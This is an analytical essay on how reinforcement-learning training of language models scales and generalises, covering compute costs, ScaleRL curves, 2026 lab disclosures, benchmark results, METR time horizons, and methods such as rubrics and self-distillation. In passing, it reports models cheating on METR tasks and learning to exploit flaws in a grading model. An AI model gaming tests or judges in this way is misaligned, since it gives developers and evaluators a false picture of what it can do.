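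The arithmetic is sound and doesn't depend on his slopes. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, nobody can increase it tenfold cheaply. How much this slows progress depends on how much each tenfold increase improves models, and on whether companies have other ways to improve them.

### Epoch AI's reply

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, the research group Epoch AI agrees that RL's gains come largely from longer outputs, and that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, doing so is often cheaper than more RL training. But RL can also enable a model to solve some tasks that it couldn't solve before, however long it thought. Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply to those tasks, because no amount of inference could substitute for the RL.

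Its first objection is that the data are limited, because Ord reads his slopes from a few points on graphs whose horizontal axes had no numbers. His paper partly answers this by reproducing a version of the o1 graphs with relative compute marked on both horizontal axes, which confirms the hundredfold range. The absolute amounts are still secret, and both graphs come from one company and one mathematics competition.

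The second objection is that better algorithms can produce a steeper curve. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny part of the budget, and Epoch AI thinks methods and training tasks have improved a good deal since. Epoch cites a study by Khatri and colleagues in which the best method's curve was more than twice as steep as that of the method DeepSeek used, though the study used much less compute than o1 or o3.

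A steeper curve would matter more than a one-off saving in compute. A method that reached every score with a tenth of the compute would add 15 points once on Ord's line, but the next 15 points would still take ten times more compute. If the slope doubled, each tenfold increase in compute would add 30 points, the same as for inference. Going from 20% to 80% would then take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000, and a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times more instead of 1,000,000. Even the 1,000-fold increase would multiply the total cost of a model like Grok 4 by about 500, so doubling the slope would soften Ord's conclusion but not overturn it.

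Epoch AI's third objection is that the price of any given level of capability falls quickly, whereas Ord treats the cost of longer reasoning as a lasting burden. The price falls because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason more briefly, and chips get cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for roughly the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that prices generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later.

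Epoch AI adds that the measurements may overstate how fast the price is falling, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks. It also says there may be a size below which a model can't be a competent general agent. The falling price also helps most with what models can already do. A dangerous capability may matter most when it first appears, and anyone who wants the best system at that point still pays the full price.

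Inference has also become more useful than Ord assumed. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving when they spend far more compute on a problem than they ever spent on one in training. If this continues, a company can train on shorter, cheaper episodes and still get better results on long problems, though the user has to pay for the extra inference.

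### ScaleRL and its ceiling

The study behind the steeper curve is the most careful public measurement of how RL scales. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour's work by one AI chip. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems from the same collection and tested the model on those every 100 steps. Then they fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

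R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Reaching 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute as reaching 10% if B is 1, but only 9 times as much if B is 2.

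They used this curve to compare training methods and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Its fitted ceiling was 0.61, higher than that of any of the four published methods they compared it with, including DeepSeek's. Some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings and fell behind in longer runs.

Several changes raised the ceiling when Khatri and colleagues tested them on a simpler starting recipe. The largest gain, from 0.52 to 0.61, came from an almost trivial change, computing the model's last layer in higher precision. This reduces a mismatch between the software that generates the model's attempts and the software that trains it, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. A different formula for turning rewards into updates also raised the ceiling by a large margin. So did leaving out problems on which every attempt got the same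 reward, and dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. These last two changes avoid using compute on attempts that carry little or no information.

Other changes mostly affected speed. The biggest speedup came from letting the chips that generate attempts keep working while others update the weights, which reduced idle time. When Khatri and colleagues took the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, the ceiling hardly changed and most of the differences were in efficiency. For example, going back to an older update formula lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. On the fitted curve, this means that getting from 10% to 90% of the gain takes about 12 times as much compute, rather than about 9 times.

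Larger models and longer answers also raised the ceiling. Allowing up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. A much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, passed the small model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute. A better base model improves more from each unit of RL compute, which is a good reason to doubt any single conversion rate between RL and pre-training compute.

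ScaleRL also complicates Ord's argument, but not in his critics' favour. He uses a straight line, which he says is presumably the middle of an S-curve. On Khatri and colleagues' fitted curve, returns are better than his in the middle and then almost disappear. At ten times C_mid, a run with B = 2 has made 99% of its possible gain, so even a million times more compute could add only the remaining 1%. But this ceiling applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. A company that reaches it can use a larger model, allow longer attempts or find new problems.

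Khatri and colleagues fitted one of these curves to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that an S-curve and a straight line both fit its runs almost perfectly, because the levelling-off usually comes after more training than most researchers can afford. Its predictions held for up to twice the compute in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. Nobody has tested either kind of curve over anything like the millionfold range that Ord's argument covers.

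### What the companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed using the measure to set shared safety limits. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), pointing out that the loss doesn't depend on RL. It therefore helps show how much RL has contributed, because if two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come from something that happened after pre-training.

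Kaplan compares the loss of several models with their scores on an index of capability. The figures for OpenAI's models, as summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), are these:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, though their losses are almost equal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved mainly by making it larger, had a much lower loss but gained only 10 points. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 (Sonnet 3.7).

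These figures show that companies' work after pre-training improved the models a great deal, but they don't refute Ord. The reasoning models also think for longer, and he would credit most of their advantage to that. The step from o1 to o3, for which he assumes ten times more RL, added 6.5 points, which is a real gain for only 10% more training compute.

OpenAI's figures do weaken another of his premises, that pre-training had stalled, though this was a fair description when he wrote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early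 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. This is possible because the test text is a small sample from the company's own code, though Mowshowitz doubts it. If the change is real, companies no longer depend on RL and longer reasoning alone, and better base models should also make RL more productive.

Anthropic's disclosure about compute may matter more. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic has confirmed this total includes RL. Its biggest models may have used more. Still, Ord puts pre-training for models of o3's generation at about 10²⁵ operations, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than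 ten times that for all their training.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a similar account, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but stressed that compute remains an important basis for research. Grok 4 also supports this view. It had more pre-training data than any earlier model and an unusually large amount of RL, yet it wasn't judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people suspect its algorithms were weaker. Ord's slopes describe the gains from more compute when the method stays the same. They may be roughly right but still predict progress poorly if methods keep changing.

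The companies still say little about how they divide training between RL and pre-training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things that companies should report, including how they allocate compute. But in December 2026, in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie was still asking them to publish even the total compute used for each model. The best public evidence on RL's share is still DeepSeek's 3.75% and the chart from xAI, both from 2025, so readers can't tell which row of the cost table applies to today's leading models.

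### Depth in one subject and breadth across many

All of these RL curves measure performance in subjects the model was trained on. Ord knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any benchmark except the AIME. Khatri and colleagues tested their models on problems held back from the training collection, and say that a full study of generalization was beyond their scope. They also found that scores on the 2024 AIME, which is also mathematics, rose along with scores on the held-back problems, and that a run trained on both mathematics and code improved predictably in both.

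In their runs that used fewer problems per step, scores on the held-back problems kept rising while scores on other benchmarks stopped improving. Anyone who looked only at the held-back scores would have thought training was still going well. Judging by the benchmarks, larger batches fixed this.

When scores in one subject rise slowly with compute, a company can spread its compute over many subjects and lose little in each. Take Ord's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase, and suppose that a company has enough RL compute to reach 80% in mathematics. If it divides that compute equally among ten subjects, the score in each is 65%, only 15 points lower. This assumes that all ten subjects follow the same curve and that practice in one does nothing for the others, which is the sceptics' own assumption. When more compute in one subject adds so little, a company has a strong reason to spend its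 next tenfold increase on new subjects. Epoch AI thinks that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into areas beyond mathematics and code, and a curve for the AIME would not show the benefit of that work.

The calculation also assumes that the company has suitable tasks in all ten subjects, which compute alone can't supply. In a separate analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI explains that OpenAI couldn't simply add more compute to the later stages of training. It would also have needed many more experiments and a lot of high-quality training data, which take time to design and collect.

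## Released models: how broad the gains have been

Since RL became a large part of training, companies have released models that people have tested on many kinds of work. These tests give rougher evidence than a training curve for one subject, but they can help show whether a model that improved at mathematics also got better at filling in forms or judging an argument, which the curve can't.

### Faster progress since 2024

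Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, GPT-5 150, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, about 154. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and AI companies' growing focus on RL, though the index accelerated five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024.

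A follow-up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested the finding more carefully on four measures of progress. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the test. One of the four measures was an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, using the formula

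chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model gets a question right half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The formula puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

Progress sped up on the capabilities index, METR's task lengths and the mathematics index. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit all three best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

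The fourth measure, from a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, even within programming, gains from RL can fail to carry over to different working conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

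Epoch AI adds that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers, and that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. A single index is also a poor guide to breadth, because a model can score higher by getting far better at code without improving at anything else.

### One release, many subjects

Scores for separate subjects better show how broad the gains have been. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on dozens of tests. These are some of the results, in percent.

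| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9 | 88.0 | 32.1 |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1 | 41.4 | 23.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a computer terminal | 37.3 | 57.9 | 20.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0 | 97.6 | 14.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer through its screen | 65.7 | 72.6 | 6.9 |
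| HealthBench Professional | Health | 60.5 | 63.4 | 2.9 |
| Internal design tasks | Design | 47.4 | 50.0 | 2.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9 | 60.3 | 0.4 |

Most of the large gains are in mathematics and computing, while scores in health, design and the life sciences changed by less than three points. But the score on DeepSWE, a programming test, hardly changed, and the score for professional work more than doubled. OpenAI says that Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", so the gain in professional work isn't good evidence that coding skill carried over.

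Astra brought huge gains in several subjects but scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad average, the Intelligence Index of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (61.2 against 60.9). These comparisons are rough because a point on one test is not worth the same as a point on another.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, had described this unevenness a year earlier. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that models could do so well on hard tests yet fail in ways no competent person would. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

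Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorizes every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate variations. He also suspects, partly from what he has heard from others, that developers take ideas for RL environments from the tests they want a new model to do well on, perhaps without meaning to. This would explain why models are less useful than their test scores suggest.

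Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But they had no need for algebra or programming, and people still learn both reliably from far less data than a model uses. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning, which AI researchers could in principle discover.

Patel objected that pre-training may give a model its 10,000 hours in every subject at once, without anyone having to choose the subjects. The analogy also combines the question of how much practice a learner needs with the question of how far the resulting skill extends. Someone who had practised everything for 10,000 hours would have an excellent career, however slowly they learned. Sutskever's view is therefore most worrying for work where nobody can supply that much practice.

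### Games without instructions

The strongest evidence against Sutskever's view comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. They rely on basic notions that everyone has, so language and factual knowledge are of little help. People can solve all of them.

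Earlier in 2026, the leading models did very poorly at these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning in them. The models often identified correctly what a single move had done but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked, and some abandoned correct ideas or kept wrong ones.

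In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions and 99.9% under conditions adapted to OpenAI's software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. From one move to the next, the standard test keeps only the notes the model writes, while OpenAI's software also preserves its hidden reasoning. The extra memory made more difference than the amount of thinking. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% under OpenAI's conditions, but only 35.2% under the standard ones.

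The foundation also compared Astra's move count on each level with the median among people who finished it, drawn from about 500 members of the public. Under OpenAI's conditions, Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they learned to win. Astra kept notes on each game's objects, rules and planned moves in a compressed private shorthand.

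This is the kind of generality Ngo describes, in which an agent handles a task it has not seen before. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that models trained heavily with RL can only repeat what they have practised. Sutskever could still be right about training, because Astra may have needed an enormous amount of practice before it could learn a new game in a few moves. DeepMind's AdA needed more than a century of play before it could do something similar in a much simpler world.

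ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The games are small, each has a definite goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Those features also make such games well suited to RL, since a developer can write thousands of them and restart them as needed. OpenAI says the settings it changed for the test do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, which leaves open whether Astra trained on similar games. If it did, the result would resemble that of the CoinRun agents, which played new levels well after practising thousands of others.

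### Computer use and grindable tasks

Operating ordinary software through a screen is one of the skills that have lagged. In June 2026, Patel blamed this mainly on such tasks being easy to check but not grindable. He also mentions that models see less high-quality visual material than text in pre-training, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

Developers can get around the obstacle by building replicas of programs such as Slack and Gmail, where agents can practise without disturbing anyone. Patel says this is slow manual work but expects models to take it over as they get better at programming, after which computer use should improve quickly.

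Earlier measurements suggested that computer use lagged behind code more in level of skill than in rate of improvement. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the screen-based tasks models could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter than the software and reasoning tasks they could complete, but that task length was growing at a similar rate in both. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, computer use was about two years behind code. METR warns that the figures for any single benchmark are noisy.

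By September 2026, three leading models had scored well on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra got 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 got 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 65.7%. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, and Sol took about 75. On ScreenSpot-Pro, another of OpenAI's computer-use tests, Astra scored 92.7% and Sol scored 76.9%. Computer use is therefore no longer a good example of something that RL can't teach.

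The scores don't refute Patel's explanation, however, and may even support it. They come from a subset of OSWorld 2.0 that runs without an internet connection, the kind of closed setting that a developer can copy and reset. Partly finished tasks also earn credit, so 72.6% doesn't mean Astra finished nearly three-quarters of them. A model could do well on this test and still struggle with a real shop's website that changes every week and blocks suspicious visitors.

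Slow progress in self-driving also fits the explanation. METR estimated from data on Tesla's system that its equivalent measure was doubling only once every 20 months. Carmakers can't replay the same near-collision a thousand times on a real road. But they can use simulators, and driving demands far more reliability than most office work, so the slow pace may have little to do with grindability.

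### Task horizons in software and beyond

METR's measure deserves a closer look because it is the most widely cited evidence on how long a task a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group arrives at it. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that can be written as

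chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ˢ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long the model works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

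*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from about threefold a year before 2024. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the same doubling time from a November report in The Information. The report also said that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

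The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 hours to 55. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, according to the technology news site eWeek (2026). ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. It found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling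 time too.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to what METR assumes, so this matters more for interpreting earlier progress than for the latest models.

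The choice of tasks is the bigger limitation for judging generality. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

METR partly addressed this in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks to the measurements, along with some that depend on judgment. In one judgment task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did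 worse than people. These results differ greatly from those on week-long programming tasks, though two tasks are a small sample and designing a test that METR would find useful is hard.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff are paid to do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

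OpenAI and Google have also published data on how their staff use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with horizons estimated from METR's chart. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon for work inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current rate. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, so the horizon for real work may be falling further behind. The comparison depends on two uncertain estimates, because the METR figures for these models are extrapolated from Epoch AI's index.

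These results suggest that current models are very strong at well-specified work and weaker at work that requires deciding what is worth doing. They don't suggest that models have stopped improving outside code.

### From short tasks to long ones

Patel doubts that training on short tasks prepares a model for long ones. The growth in METR's time horizons, from a few minutes to a week in a few years, seems to be evidence against this, but companies may have trained on longer tasks all along. An agent that works five times as fast as a person can finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in eight, and a company with enough chips can run many attempts at once.

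Longer horizons could also come from fewer mistakes. If a model has the same small chance of a fatal error in every hour's worth of human work, halving that chance would double the horizon, even if the model trained only on short tasks. On this account, a long task is just a series of short ones, so reliability on short tasks automatically carries over to long ones.

METR's results for GPT-5 count against the simplest version of that account. The model had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If errors were random and a model had an even chance on every task, it would fail all six runs on only one task in 64. That GPT-5 consistently failed a third of them suggests it lacked something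 those tasks required. A longer horizon may therefore mean that a model has learned more kinds of work, which would again depend on how varied its training was.

Models have quickly improved at handling long texts, the separate problem that Amodei raised. On a test of finding particular items in texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can also keep notes after its context fills up and search what came before. Finding a passage is much easier than carrying out a plan, but a model can't carry out a long plan if it can't retrieve its earlier decisions.

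There is some direct evidence that training on easier or shorter work carries over to harder or longer work of the same kind. Xi and colleagues' model improved greatly on difficult shopping tasks after training only on easy ones, and Tillman reports that some models keep improving when they use far more compute on a problem than they did in training. Neither result involves a project that lasts for months and gives feedback only at the end, so we don't yet know whether training on shorter tasks would carry over to building a company or winning an election.

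### What lay behind the gains

If a company's general-purpose model could design new proteins, a task usually done by specialized biology models, it would be hard to tell how much of that ability came from RL.

This would be a remarkable case of transfer if the company had never trained the model on anything like protein design, but the pre-training data would presumably include a great deal of published biology, and the company might also have trained the model for such work directly. OpenAI, for example, has an internal benchmark for medicinal chemistry, and a company that measures a skill may well train for it. The model might also have applied programming skills it learned through RL to knowledge from pre-training. That would be a valuable kind of transfer, because code is useful in nearly every science. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each of these contributed.

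The same uncertainty applies to the acceleration since 2024. Epoch AI points out that companies started using more RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning within a few months of one another. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to advances in pre-training, RL and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. OpenAI's base models also seem to have been improving faster since early 2026.

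Gaps in ability are as hard to interpret as gains. When models fail to design a useful test for METR, the sceptic's explanation may be right that skill in code doesn't extend to judgment, but it may also be that nobody has yet built training tasks for that kind of judgment, or that the base model knows too little about what makes a test useful. No result could count against a sceptic who attributes every gain to targeted training and every gap to a failure of transfer, and an optimist can make the opposite mistake.

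A company could resolve much of this uncertainty by leaving one whole subject out of a large model's RL and publishing the model's scores in that subject from before and after the RL. Researchers have run such experiments on small models whose training they controlled, but only the companies can run them on the strongest models.

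## Attempts to make RL training more general

The argument that dangerous AI will take longer to arrive depends on RL staying narrow, and companies and researchers are working hard to make it more general. Some are training models in many more environments or looking for feedback that carries more information than pass or fail. Others want models to learn from their work after release, or to practise in simulators the models build themselves. AI systems may also help to find a better training method.

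### Thousands of environments

The companies' main approach is to train a model in many different environments, in the hope that it will learn skills that the environments have in common, such as how to keep making progress for weeks despite errors and unclear instructions. This requires a large supply of tasks, which are easiest to produce in programming.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how developers turn the public history of software projects into training tasks. (This is Dylan Patel of the newsletter SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) One pipeline, SWE-rebench, starts with about 450,000 changes that programmers made to 30,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It keeps changes that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model then writes instructions for installing each program, and the pipeline runs the tests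 before and after the programmer's change. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the change and all the failing tests pass after it, with no other tests broken. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every 20 changes. In training, the agent receives the unrepaired program and is rewarded for making the failing tests pass.

Another pipeline, SWE-smith, creates tasks by adding bugs to working programs. A language model may add a subtle error to a function, or a script may delete a loop. The pipeline keeps the altered program if it fails at least one existing test. Because this method doesn't need a record of a real bug fix, it can produce many tasks from a single project. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

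Other environments take more labour. A working copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Buying 500 would cost only $10 million, and a company can reuse them for later models. Vendors also build copies of workplace software and combine them. An agent might be halfway through a programming task when a simulated colleague messages it to ask for something different. For work in medicine, law or finance, companies hire professionals to design the tasks, write example solutions and decide how to score the agent's work.

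At these prices, a company can afford to cover much ordinary office work, even if no skills transfer between environments. Kourabi and Patel attribute recent models' better spreadsheets and slides directly to extra RL of this kind. They also cite GDPval, an OpenAI test of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, on which experts judged GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a professional's 71% of the time. But the companies hire the same sorts of experts to write training tasks as to write such tests. A high score therefore shows that a model has many skills, but not how well it would do in an occupation that nobody had prepared it for.

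The bet depends on how performance outside the training environments changes as their number grows. In CoinRun, training on more levels steadily raised success on new ones. Testing for a similar trend in office work would require environments from different makers, because tasks from one pipeline may share features that a model can exploit, as XLand's did. Xi and colleagues' experiments used five environments, far too few to show such a trend.

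### Partial credit, rubrics and judges

More environments don't help much if a long episode still ends in a single pass or fail. In an essay for Interconnects, Lambert estimates that models in RL training at the time produced 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, while the next tasks people discuss would take 1 million to 100 million. One solution is to score the steps along the way. Researchers once thought this the most promising route for mathematics and code, but rewarding correct final answers on a larger scale worked better. Lambert doubts that this simpler approach will keep working as rewards get rarer. He also thinks that OpenAI's Deep Research, which can use millions of tokens on one report, probably learned the component skills separately, and that prompting and longer running time account for the rest of its performance.

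For work with no single right answer, developers use rubrics, which are lists of specific things a good answer should contain. A rubric for a legal memo might have ten items, including whether it names the controlling precedent and whether it gives the filing deadline. Another language model grades the answer by checking each item. Contractors write most rubrics, though a few companies are trying to have models write them.

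A rubric with ten yes/no items can carry at most 10 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pass/fail reward. If the episode is a million tokens long, pre-training still supplies about 300,000 times as much information per token. Rubrics therefore do little to fix the shortage of information that worries Ord. They matter more because they let RL train on subjects where no program can check the result.

The judge is the weak point because a model can learn to exploit its flaws. DeepSeek had to limit its use of a learned helpfulness score for this reason. Asking the judge specific questions should make it harder to exploit than asking for a general impression of helpfulness, but a model could still learn to mention a precedent without understanding why it matters.

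### On-policy self-distillation

A more ambitious idea is to use feedback in words. A failed program often produces an error message that gives the line where it crashed, but ordinary RL reduces this message to a reward of zero. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher. The student is given only the task, while the teacher is also given extra context. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's on the student's own attempts, which is what "on-policy" means. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the extra context can be a demonstration supplied beforehand or feedback that arrives afterwards.

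Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give an example of a single update with their version, called SDPO. They ask a model for a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes one that uses "range(1, n + 1)", which in Python includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It rereads the original one with the feedback in view and assigns new probabilities to the tokens at each position. For each possible token, the algorithm then calculates

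advantage = log(probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it)

Suppose that after "range(1, n", the student gave " + 1" a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 10%, and that with the feedback these become 20% and 80%. In natural logarithms, the advantage is −1.50 for " + 1" and +2.08 for the bracket. Tokens earlier in the function get advantages near zero, because the feedback hardly changes their probabilities. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that, without the feedback, the model is somewhat more likely to close the bracket at that point. Ordinary RL would have given every token in the failed answer the same negative advantage, which wouldn't show that " + 1" was the mistake or that the bracket was the correction.

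SDPO addresses the credit-assignment problem directly and needs only one extra reading of each attempt, which is much faster than generating a new one. In practice, the teacher's weights have to change more slowly than the student's, or training becomes unstable. If the feedback is only pass or fail, SDPO shows the teacher a successful attempt at the same question instead.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competitive programming problems with a Qwen model of 8 billion weights. SDPO raised the model's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of DeepSeek's method raised it to 41.2%. SDPO needed only a quarter as many attempts to reach 41.2%. Its advantage grew with the size of the model, but it did worse than ordinary RL on a model with 1.5 billion weights, probably because a weak model can't make much use of feedback.

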